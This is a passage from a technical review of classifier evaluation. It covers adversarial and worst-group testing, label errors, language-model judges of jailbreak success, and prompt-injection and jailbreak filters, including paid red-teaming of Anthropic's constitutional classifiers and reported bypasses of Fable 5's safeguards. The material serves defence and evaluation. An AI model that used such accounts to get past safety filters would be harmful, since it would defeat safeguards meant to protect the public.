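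A network's good score also doesn't carry over to a smaller copy. The leading networks are large, and a bank might prefer to train a small filter to imitate one. Lee and Chung (2025), in *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation*, tried this on CIFAR-10. A small network that learned from the 73.71% leader had 44.07% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 52.21% for one that learned from a network with a score of 56.94%. The leader was very confident even about pictures altered to fool the small network, and Lee and Chung link that confidence to overfitting in the copy. The bank would therefore have to test the filter it deploys under attack, rather than rely on the large network's score.

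### Worst-group accuracy

Testers measure worst-group accuracy by sorting the test set into groups, scoring each group separately and reporting the lowest score. Sagawa and colleagues used this measure to find that their Waterbirds network relied on the background. The test needs no attack, and an attacker who changes only the mixture of groups cannot push accuracy below the lowest score.

Testing by group works only for groups that somebody has thought of. If the bank sorts its messages by whether they contain the word "parcel", it will discover that the filter relies on that word. But both groups contain messages with formal greetings, so the bank won't discover that the filter also lets through any message with such a greeting.

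Wrong labels can distort the result even when the groups are right. A test set of 10,000 messages with the same make-up as the archive contains about 400 frauds that don't mention parcels. Staff caught 100 of them and labelled the other 300 "legitimate". Suppose the filter stops 60 of the 100 and none of the 300. The bank would measure 60% accuracy on frauds without parcels, but the true figure is 15%. The frauds that staff caught are probably the easier ones, so the measured figure is likely to be too high.

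Scores for rare groups are also imprecise because these groups have few test examples. In the standard test for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the worst group is blond men, with only 180 pictures. If a network gets 80% of those right, the margin of sampling error is about 6 percentage points. When a test covers many groups, the lowest score is also usually too low, because it is the minimum of many noisy scores. If a filter's true accuracy is 90% on each of 20 groups, and each group has 50 test messages, the worst group would typically score around 82%. The bank should therefore test the worst group again on new messages before it acts on the score.

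### Attacks on shifted data

RobustBench tests classifiers by attacking pictures from the same source as the training data. A fraud filter will face attacks on messages that differ from those it was trained on, and it could lose its robustness on them even if its ordinary accuracy held up. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested 706 networks for this loss of robustness in *OODRobustBench*, and they had trained most of the networks themselves.

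OODRobustBench tests networks on 23 data shifts. Eight are new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that other researchers collected in different ways, and the other 15 are corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. On each shifted set, it runs the kind of attack that the network was trained against. It also runs six unfamiliar attacks on the original images, including larger perturbations, colour changes and slight warping. Every network needs 80 rounds of attack, 79 for the data shifts and one for the original images, so the benchmark replaces AutoAttack with a method that is about 32 times faster and gives similar results.

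The table shows the average loss of robust accuracy in percentage points. The last two columns give a predicted ceiling, the robust accuracy expected from a network that was perfectly robust on the original data.

| Training data and attack | Loss on shifted data | Loss under new attacks | Ceiling on shifted data | Ceiling under new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 18 | 18 | 66% | 52% |
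| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 42 | 71% | 35% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 27 | 22 | 43% | 52% |

Li and colleagues note that the most robust networks lost the most robustness under shift, and describe this as diminishing returns. In their main CIFAR-10 comparison, the best network's robustness fell from 70.7% to 40.1%, averaged over both kinds of shift, and the weakest network's fell from 43.3% to 25.0%. But the best kept 57% of its robustness and the weakest 58%, so the loss looks roughly proportional to the starting robustness, and the best network was still well ahead after the shift.

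Robustness on the original data predicts robustness on shifted data quite well. For most data shifts, a linear fit between the two explains more than 90% of the variation between networks. An earlier analysis by RobustBench found such a relationship for only three shifts and 39 networks, according to OODRobustBench's website. On CIFAR-10, ordinary accuracy showed no clear relationship with robustness after a shift, so it can't replace original robustness as a predictor.

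The line is less useful for choosing between good networks. It fits poorly for fog, changed contrast and some kinds of noise, and the fit for those shifts got worse when Li and colleagues left out the weaker networks. One defence ranked 22nd on the original data but 57th overall. It lost 46 points when they added Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9. Another rose from 70th to 3rd because it resisted the unfamiliar attacks. On CIFAR-10, robustness to ordinary small changes barely predicted robustness to two of those attacks, one of which warps the picture.

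The ceilings are the most speculative part, because they come from extending each line to 100% robustness, while the best CIFAR-10 network in the comparison had reached about 71%. They still suggest that higher scores on the usual test won't be enough by themselves, at least if new methods resemble the old ones.

All 23 data shifts change the pictures and keep the classes, so they are meant to represent covariate shift. They don't test what happens when the label of an old message changes, as with the bank's text about confirming an address. For covariate shift, the bank could copy the method by holding out one source of messages at a time, training the filter on the rest and attacking it on the held-out source, though this would cover only sources the bank already has.

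### Predicting accuracy without labels

New messages arrive every day, but their labels may take months. Several methods estimate a filter's accuracy on these messages in the meantime. One uses the filter's confidence. Suppose the filter is right on 95% of some labelled messages, and its confidence exceeds 0.8 on 95% of them. If its confidence exceeds 0.8 on only 88% of the new messages, the method predicts 88% accuracy. Another method measures how often several filters agree, since filters that start to disagree have probably become less accurate.

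In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they ranked the models by predicted and by actual accuracy and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship and −1 means the reverse order. They called a method effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

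Nine of the ten methods were effective on artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. The confidence method scored 0.95 and the agreement method 0.99. Earlier studies had relied mostly on tests like this one. Results were much less consistent on natural shifts, and no method was effective on two collections of wildlife photographs from different camera locations.

Results were worst on datasets with a strong spurious feature, when the new data consisted only of the worst group. The average correlation was 0.06 on Waterbirds, 0.04 on CelebA and −0.25 on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays. One method scored −0.96 on Waterbirds, so the model it ranked best would have been one of the worst. The 30 Waterbirds models came from only six training set-ups, with five random seeds each, so the −0.96 could mostly reflect differences between the set-ups.

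Yu and colleagues suggest that the models are confident about their mistakes. A network that has learned to associate blond hair with women will confidently classify a blond man as not blond. To test this, they measured the correlations separately for each category of object in another dataset, where the groups had no strong spurious feature. The correlations for five of the methods averaged between 0.64 and 0.79. A filter that relies on the word "parcel" would presumably pass a pension scam just as confidently, and the confidence method would count that verdict as correct.

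The two text datasets gave better results. Confidence scored 0.75 on product reviews and 0.81 on online comments, and agreement scored 0.81 and 0.82. The bank could reasonably use either method as an early warning. But these scores measure how well each method ranked the models, so they don't show that the predicted accuracy was close. Also, nobody chose the texts in these datasets to fool the models, whereas a fraudster who can see which scams get through will favour those that the filter passes with high confidence.

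No method of this kind can detect a pure conditional shift. When the bank's own text about confirming an address became a scam in April, its wording didn't change, so every filter classified it as it had in March, with the same confidence.

### Wrong labels in the test set

A label audit looks for test examples whose recorded label is wrong. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller used trained models to flag suspicious labels, then paid online workers to check them. About half of the flagged labels were wrong. These confirmed errors imply an average error rate of at least 3.3% across ten test sets. The rate is a minimum because the workers checked only the flagged labels.

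Even a few wrong labels can badly distort a measured error rate. Write $m$ for the measured error, $e$ for the true error and η for the share of wrong labels in the test set. Then

$$|m-\eta| \le e \le m+\eta.$$

The bank measured an error of 1%, but if 3% of its test labels are wrong, the true error is between 2% and 4%. Of the 10,000 test messages, 300 are frauds labelled "legitimate". The filter disagreed with only 100 recorded labels, so it must have agreed with at least 200 of the wrong ones. It therefore misses at least 200 of the roughly 1,000 frauds, or one in five.

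The same labels can also rank a worse filter above a better one. A perfect filter would disagree with all 300 wrong labels and have a measured error of 3%, while a filter that repeated every one of the staff's mistakes would have a measured error of zero. Northcutt and colleagues found a milder form of this on ImageNet. When they corrected the labels and gave the originally mislabelled pictures somewhat more weight, a smaller network overtook a larger one, which suggests that the larger network had learned more of the labelling errors.

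Larson and Leach's scanned documents are a more extreme case. The best classifier's measured error is 1.2%, but its true error is between 9.3% and 11.7% if the test portion has the same share of wrong labels as the whole collection.

Wrong labels also weaken the upper bound that an attack-based test gives on robust accuracy. If a network classifies a mislabelled picture correctly, and keeps doing so under attack, the test still counts a failure. True robust accuracy can therefore exceed the measured figure by as much as η, so the figure is an upper bound only on robust accuracy measured against the recorded labels.

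An audit that relies on a model misses the errors that the model has learned. The bank's filter trained on 3,000 frauds labelled "legitimate" and may well miss the same kind of error in the test set. Staff could instead reread a random sample of 500 archive messages labelled "legitimate". They should find about 16 frauds, an error rate of 3.2%, give or take 1.5 percentage points. The bank would then know roughly how common these errors are, but most of the wrong labels would remain unidentified. The estimate also assumes that staff recognise the frauds on a second reading.

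### Language models as judges

Some tests have no recorded labels. When researchers attack a language model to see whether it will help with harmful requests, they need to decide whether each response is harmful. They often use another language model, known as a judge, to do this. The judge is also a classifier, and people usually check it on responses that differ from those an attack produces.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared an automatic judge's verdicts with human ratings. The study drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a standard list of 400 harmful requests, and put them to four openly available language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five common attack methods. The judge flagged responses as harmful, and people rated 6,642 of those from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The study counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. It reports 1,437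 harmful responses and 5,205 harmless ones, but swaps the two percentages. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the rated responses were false alarms.

The study then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack. The judges' average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, and guessing would get 50%. Their accuracy depended on the attack, the model attacked and the type of request, and these effects interacted. For example, on responses to unmodified requests, one judge was right 45% of the time for an 8-billion-parameter model and 58% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter one.

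Changing the threshold would not have helped much. In the study, one judge scored a harmful response above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, and random guessing would give 50%. Using several judges didn't solve the problem either, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

These errors can make an attack look more successful than it is. One of the five methods makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, and one flagged response is enough to count as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, 10,000 harmless responses produce about ten false alarms. In one comparison, this method had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the study corrected for false alarms.

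The name "coin flip" overstates how unreliable the judges are in ordinary use. Every response in the study had already been flagged as harmful by one judge, so the easy cases, mostly plain refusals, were missing. On a typical mix of responses, the judges would be right more often. The human raters also looked for willingness to help and ignored whether the instructions would work, so a judge with a different definition of harm would score lower for that reason. But a reported success rate depends on the flagged responses, and the judges did badly on those.

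The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first, and correcting success rates for the judge's false alarms. It also offers a set of 41 requests on which the judges averaged 70%. Part of that improvement may be luck, because the study chose the 41 by how well the same judges had done on them. A bank that used a language model to label its messages would need people to check a sample of the labels, and to check again whenever fraudsters changed their methods.

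### The tests side by side

| Test | Failure found | Failure missed |
|---|---|---|
| Attack-based test | Misclassified inputs within the budget | Inputs the search overlooked, larger changes |
| Worst-group accuracy | Reliance on a known spurious feature | Groups that nobody has identified |
| Attacks on shifted data | Robustness that disappears under the shifts tested | Other shifts and attacks, changed labels |
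| Accuracy prediction without labels | Lower accuracy on corrupted or unfamiliar inputs | Confident mistakes, conditional shift |
| Label audit | Wrong labels that look suspicious | Errors that the model or the checkers share |
| Language-model judge | Harmful responses like those it was checked on | Harmful responses in an unfamiliar style |

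## Classifiers that screen prompts to language models

Suppose the bank adds a chat assistant to its website. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a prompt, and some people will try to misuse it. One method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Another is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads for someone else, such as an email. To stop both, companies often use a classifier that labels each prompt "malicious" or "harmless" and blocks the malicious ones before they reach the model. Some of these classifiers also check the model's replies.

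The training data for prompt filters have much the same bias as the bank's archive, where most of the known frauds came from one mailbox. Developers usually take example attacks from collections compiled by security researchers. The harmless examples come from other sources, such as office emails or questions written to train chatbots. A filter can then do well by learning to tell the collections apart.

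Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Two shared a format, so Fomin merged them for most tests. Of the resulting 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts. A classifier that could identify only which dataset a prompt came from would be right about 90% of the time if it always gave that dataset's more common label.

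Test sets can have the same fault. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) tests filters on prompts from outside their training data, but one of its test sets takes attacks from one collection and harmless prompts from another. The harmless prompts resemble attacks, which makes the test harder. A difference in style between the two collections could still raise or lower a filter's score.

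### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin's classifiers were linear probes. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The main probe used the 4,096 activations from the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model made by Meta.

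Fomin used the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a probe separates the two classes. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher splits the pooled data at random into, say, five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until every part has served as the test set. The Llama probe had an AUC of 0.996 on this test, but every test prompt came from a dataset that the probe had also trained on. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, Fomin trained the probe on all the datasets except one, tested it on the missing one, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means that the probe misranked about 88 in every 1,000 pairs of prompts, up from about 4.

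| Language model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with the dataset held out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports that the gap is 8.0 to 16.5 points across the four models, where a point is 0.01 of AUC (though the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9). The gap is wider for the two smaller models, but both are Qwen models, so size may not be the reason. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.910 with datasets held out, no better than the one with 8 billion.

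The bank would probably notice the false alarms first. One of the datasets consists of harmless office emails from Enron, a former energy company. A probe trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the emails in this dataset, while a probe trained on no Enron emails flagged 17.4%. When Fomin left other datasets out of training, the effect was hard to predict. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on one mixed dataset and by 25.4 on another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in one collection, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

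The best threshold for flagging a prompt also varied, from a score of 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. A developer who picks a new threshold for every test set will therefore report results that a deployed filter, with a single threshold, can't match. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) criticise this practice in *Gate AI*. They evaluated a detector on 16 public benchmarks with one threshold, chosen to keep false alarms at or below 1%, and also ran leave-one-dataset-out tests.

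*PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested prompt-injection detectors on harmless questions about security and found that a detector could be nearly perfect on familiar data and still block a large share of these questions. No threshold kept false alarms on the questions to 10% while keeping the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, at 0.95 or above. Many of the blocked questions scored about as high as real attacks. Security vocabulary may be a spurious feature here, as the word "parcel" was for the fraud filter.

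### Looking for the shortcuts

Fomin calls a feature a dataset shortcut if its usefulness for prediction depends on particular datasets being in the training data. Individual activations are hard to interpret, so Fomin looked for shortcuts with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any given prompt. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as computer code or the layout of an email.

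Let $w_j$ be the weight of feature $j$ in a probe trained on every dataset, and $w_j^{(-i)}$ its weight when dataset $i$ is left out. The feature's retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

If the word "parcel" has a weight of 2 in the bank's fraud filter, and 0.1 after the bank removes the parcel mailbox from the archive, its retention is at most 0.05. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama, and 44% were on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7.

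Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious, either. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack may lose its weight when that dataset is removed from the training data.

Fomin also trained a classifier to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The information needed for a shortcut is therefore easy to find in the activations, though this doesn't show that the attack probes use it. Deleting the 14 shortcut features found on Llama changed the average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features could replace them, so Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

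Another experiment helps explain why the gap is hard to close. Fomin removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the dataset, and accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 points. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to also help identify attacks, so removing it makes the classifier less accurate.

This was one of seven standard remedies that Fomin tried. Others gave more weight to small datasets, balanced the classes, or trained a network so that its features no longer revealed which dataset an example came from. They changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points, so none came close to closing the gap. However, Fomin didn't tune them exhaustively.

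Part of the gap may arise because a held-out dataset can contain kinds of attack that are rare in the training data. A filter needs examples of such attacks whether or not it relies on shortcuts. When Fomin held out whole categories of prompts instead of single datasets, accuracy fell by another 2.6 points. More varied training data might therefore help where the seven remedies didn't.

Fomin also points out that leave-one-dataset-out testing measures the effect of a shift in the data, not what an attacker could do by adapting to the filter, since the held-out prompts were not written to defeat these probes.

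### Public prompts and new ones

Developers can download the public datasets too, so a filter's score on them may partly reflect training on the same prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available filters on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public collections and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points.

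Young suggests that the drop may come from contamination, meaning that the filters' training data included the public test prompts or copies of them. But the public set also has a larger share of harmless prompts, about 38% compared with 7% in the new set, so a filter that lets nearly everything through will lose accuracy on the new set even if it is no worse at catching attacks. Young's totals allow a rough estimate of the share of harmful prompts each filter caught. The ranges in the last two columns cover every possible result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

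| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, even though it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both sets. Its drop comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts in the two sets. Qwen3Guard caught far fewer of the new attacks, so the mix alone doesn't explain its drop.

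Qwen3Guard's lower score on the new prompts still has more than one possible explanation. The new prompts were of different kinds from the public ones, and Young acknowledges that they may favour styles of attack that seemed likely to succeed. A filter that had never been trained on the public prompts might also do worse on the new ones. Fomin's cross-validation results show that a filter can also do well on a public collection because it trained on similar prompts, without having seen the test prompts themselves. The gap could therefore reflect memorisation, familiarity, difficulty or a mixture of them, and Young agrees that contamination remains unproven. Testing Qwen3Guard on new prompts of the same kinds as the public ones could help separate these explanations. If it still caught 90% of them, memorised test prompts could not explain its public score.

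Young also argues that the main measure of a filter should be its ability to generalise, ahead of overall accuracy. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B ranks first by that standard, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set, and a filter that blocked prompts at random would catch the same share of both. Granite's catch rate is also hard to interpret, because Young reports that it let through only 12.5% of harmful prompts. More than a third of its answers to them must therefore have been neither a clear "block" nor a clear "allow". A bank choosing a filter would learn more from the share of new attacks it catches and the share of harmless prompts it blocks.

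### Filters that paid attackers have tested

The strongest evidence that prompt filters can withstand attacks comes from developers who paid outsiders to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, trains its filters on synthetic data. The developers write a set of rules, called a constitution, that define harmful and permitted content, and use them to generate many training examples. They also add large pools of harmless prompts and replies to reduce false alarms. If the same process writes both the harmful and the harmless examples, their style should reveal less about their labels, though adding harmless text from other sources could make style a clue to the label again.

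Attackers in these tests look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every forbidden question in some field. In the first test, described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months looking for one. An attack counted as universal only if it got the model to answer all ten of the test's forbidden questions in detail.

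In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report tests of a newer system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe, similar to Fomin's, checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, with rewards of up to $35,000. One attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives, but no attack did so for all eight.

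A filter that blocked everything would also pass this test, so false alarms matter just as much. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries. This is far better than anything in Fomin's tests, but the comparison favours the system because few people ask about such weapons, while Fomin's probes had to recognise many kinds of attack. Broader filters trigger more often. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the filters on its Fable 5 model, which cover most of biology and much of cybersecurity, triggered in up to 5% of sessions at launch.

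### What hours of attack can show

If attackers like those in the 2026 test found a universal jailbreak once every 580 hours on average, there would still be a 5% chance that they found none in 1,736 hours. So with 95% confidence, the test rules out only success rates higher than one per 580 hours, and a team of ten could put in 580 hours in a week and a half. The calculation also assumes that later attackers resemble the ones in the test, but someone who stands to gain much more than $35,000 may bring more skill and better tools.

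Small numbers also make it hard to compare versions. Attackers on the previous generation of Anthropic's filters found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. A single success in 198,000 attempts against the newer system therefore isn't enough to establish that it is stronger, though it may well be. Cunningham and colleagues also changed some of the questions and the rewards between the two tests.

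Even a large test can miss universal jailbreaks. Attackers in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts on an intermediate version of the classifier without finding one. Experts outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Before Fable 5's release in June 2026, outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours on its cybersecurity filters without finding a universal jailbreak. The UK government's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a much shorter test. According to interim results reported in SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the institute got past the filters on single questions within a few hours and on some longer tasks after about two days, but did not complete a full attack.

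Within days of the release, researchers at Amazon reported a narrower bypass, and the US government restricted access to the model after learning of the bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass was minor because weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms on ordinary programming work. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. At the end of June, Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for the model.

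Anthropic has drafted a scale that grades bypasses by what they let an attacker do, how many tasks they work on, and how easy they are to find and use, because a simple count doesn't separate trivial bypasses from serious ones. The draft also lists fraud and scams as outside the scope of the cybersecurity filters, so the bank couldn't take the hours spent attacking those filters as evidence that its assistant would refuse to help a fraudster.

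Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes breaking the cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and the company says it aims to make attacks take so much time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them widely. Hours spent attacking the safeguards are reasonable evidence for that aim, because they measure how much work an attack takes. This evidence is most useful to a developer who watches for attacks and can retrain quickly. If a bank updated its filter once a year, an attacker would have months to use any weakness he found.

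Retraining has a drawback too, because hours spent attacking the old version of a filter are weaker evidence about the new one. This applies to the biology filter described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which the company retrained on new data produced from rewritten rules. In tests, the new version triggered about 85% fewer times.

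## Certificates for a single input

An attack can fail because the filter is robust or because the search missed the message that would have worked. A certificate rules out the second explanation. A local robustness certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the same verdict on every input within a distance $R$ of one particular input $x$:

$$f(x')=f(x)\quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x'-x\rVert\le R.$$

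$R$ is the certified radius. Each input has its own, and it may be almost zero for an input close to the boundary between two classes. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that robustness and certifiability are separate properties. A network can be hard to fool even if nobody can prove it, and a simple linear filter is easy to certify even if its radii are tiny.

The two main ways to find $R$ are to calculate how much the network's output can change and to replace the network's prediction with a vote.

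### Bounding the output layer by layer

Bound propagation starts from the range of values an attacker can give each input number, then works out the range each layer can produce from the range before it. Suppose a filter takes one number $x$, computes $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, 2x-1)$, and labels a message as fraud if the score $2a - b - 0.5$ is above zero. At $x = 1$ the score is 0.5. If an attacker can move $x$ by 0.1, then $a$ is at least 0.9 and $b$ is at most 1.2. The score is therefore at least 1.8 − 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the attacker can't change the verdict.

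If the attacker can move $x$ by 0.2, the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.3, so there is no certificate. The verdict is still as safe as before, because the score is 0.5 for every $x$ above 0.5. The calculation combined the lowest $a$ with the highest $b$, and no single $x$ produces both. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so a failure to certify is not evidence that an attack exists.

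Exact methods avoid the error by working through the cases. However, Brau and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete for common kinds of network, so no known method is fast on every instance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that exact methods had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

A much cheaper approach keeps only one number per layer, its Lipschitz constant, and multiplies these numbers together to bound the constant $L$ of the whole network. If distance is straight-line distance, the certified radius is

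$$R=\frac{\text{highest score}-\text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

Moving the input by $r$ moves the list of scores by at most $Lr$. The gap between two scores closes fastest when the higher one falls and the lower one rises by the same amount, which narrows the gap by √2 for each unit the list moves. With scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and $L$ = 1, the certified radius is 0.42. But ten layers with a constant of 2 each give a bound of 1,024 on $L$, which reduces the certified radius to 0.0004.

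Designers therefore build networks in which no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Certifying an input then takes a single pass through the network. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used weights that only rotate or reflect the data. They trained networks with one to two billion parameters, whereas most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million.

### Voting over noisy copies

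Randomised smoothing works with any network. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and runs the network on them all. The smoothed classifier returns the class the network chose most often. Cohen and colleagues proved how far an attacker has to move the input before that class can change.

With two classes, the proof assumes that the winner's share of the vote is at least $p$, which is above 1/2. An attacker who adds δ to the input shifts every noisy copy by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winner a share of $p$ before the shift, the worst case is the classifier for which that share falls most. The shift makes copies far along the direction of δ more likely and those on the opposite side less likely. The worst classifier therefore gives the winning label to every copy up to some cut-off along that direction, and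 the other label to every copy beyond it.

Write Φ(t) for the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $t$, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The winner's share is $p$ before the shift, so the cut-off must lie at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p) from $x$. The shift moves the centre of the cloud towards the cut-off by ‖δ‖, and the winner's share becomes

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

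This is above 1/2 whenever the expression in brackets is positive, which gives

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and $R$ is about 1.16. With $p$ = 0.6, $R$ is only about 0.13. Cohen and colleagues also proved that $p$ alone cannot certify a larger radius, because some classifiers with the same $p$ change their smoothed prediction just beyond $R$.

For a large network, $p$ has to be estimated from a sample. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each input and computed a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If about 99,100 copies are assigned to the winning class, the bound is 0.99. Even if all of them are, the bound is only 0.99993, so with σ = 0.5 no input can have a certified radius above about 1.9. With 100 copies, the limit would be 0.75. Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

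More noise gives a larger radius for the same vote, but it also makes inputs harder for the network to classify. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, 67% of predictions were correct, and 49% were both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1, 44% were correct, and 12% were both correct and certified at a radius of 3.

If the bank smoothed its filter by adding noise to the list of numbers that represents each message, the radius would be a distance between such lists. Changing two characters might move the list by less than 1.16 or by much more, so the bank would need further work to translate the certificate into a limit on edits.

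### Constant does not mean correct

Neither method uses the true label of $x$. Both prove that the verdict is constant around $x$, so if it is wrong at $x$, it is wrong throughout the certified region. Brau and colleagues write that certifying correctness would require the model to access the truth while in use, and that no current approach comes close.

In the bank's archive, three quarters of the frauds that aren't parcel notices are labeled "legitimate". Suppose forty of them are pension scams written from one template, and staff caught only five. A filter trained on this archive would probably learn that such messages are harmless. If the filter labels 99% of the noisy copies of the next such scam "legitimate", the bank gets a valid certificate with a radius of 1.16, even though the certified label is wrong. A larger radius would be worse, because the fraudster could change his message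 more and still get it past the filter.

Smoothing removes isolated errors. It would correct all 3,000 errors in the filter that is wrong only at the mislabelled messages, because a noisy copy of a message almost never lands exactly on one of those points. Smoothing can't correct the errors on pension scams, because most of the labels there are wrong and the noisy copies land among more wrong labels.

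A spurious feature can produce the same result without any wrong labels. Suppose a network has learned from Waterbirds to rely on the background and is given a picture of a land bird in front of a lake. Moderate noise leaves the lake visible, so the network classifies nearly every noisy copy as "waterbird" and gets a large certified radius for a wrong answer. A network that relied on the shape of the beak might get a smaller radius, because noise hides a beak more easily than a lake. In Moayeri and colleagues' experiments with tinted pictures, networks withstood attacks better when the spurious tint predicted the label more reliably. A bank that chose its filter by average certified radius could end up with one that relies heavily on the word "parcel".

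### Certified accuracy

Only a labelled test set can show whether certified predictions are correct. Certified accuracy at radius $R$ is the share of test inputs for which the prediction matches the recorded label and the certified radius is at least $R$. *LiST* (2026) explains that this is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, which complements the upper bound from attacks.

The share of inputs with a certificate can be much higher than certified accuracy, which counts only certified predictions that match the label. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, smoothed a vision transformer, a large image network, and used a second network to remove the noise from each copy before the transformer classified it. At a radius of 0.5, 68.4% of ImageNet pictures received a certificate, but only 51.6% also had a prediction that matched the label,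 so about one certificate in four was for a prediction that disagreed with the label.

Some of those disagreements may be errors in ImageNet's labels. Wrong test labels can also make a filter look better than it is, because a fraud labelled "legitimate" counts as correct when the filter certifies it as legitimate. Certified accuracy is then a lower bound only on how often the filter robustly agrees with the recorded labels. It also describes only inputs from the same source as the test set, and bounds for a changed distribution need additional assumptions.

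The table sets recent certified accuracies beside the best attack-tested figure for CIFAR-10. "Length" is the straight-line size of the change.

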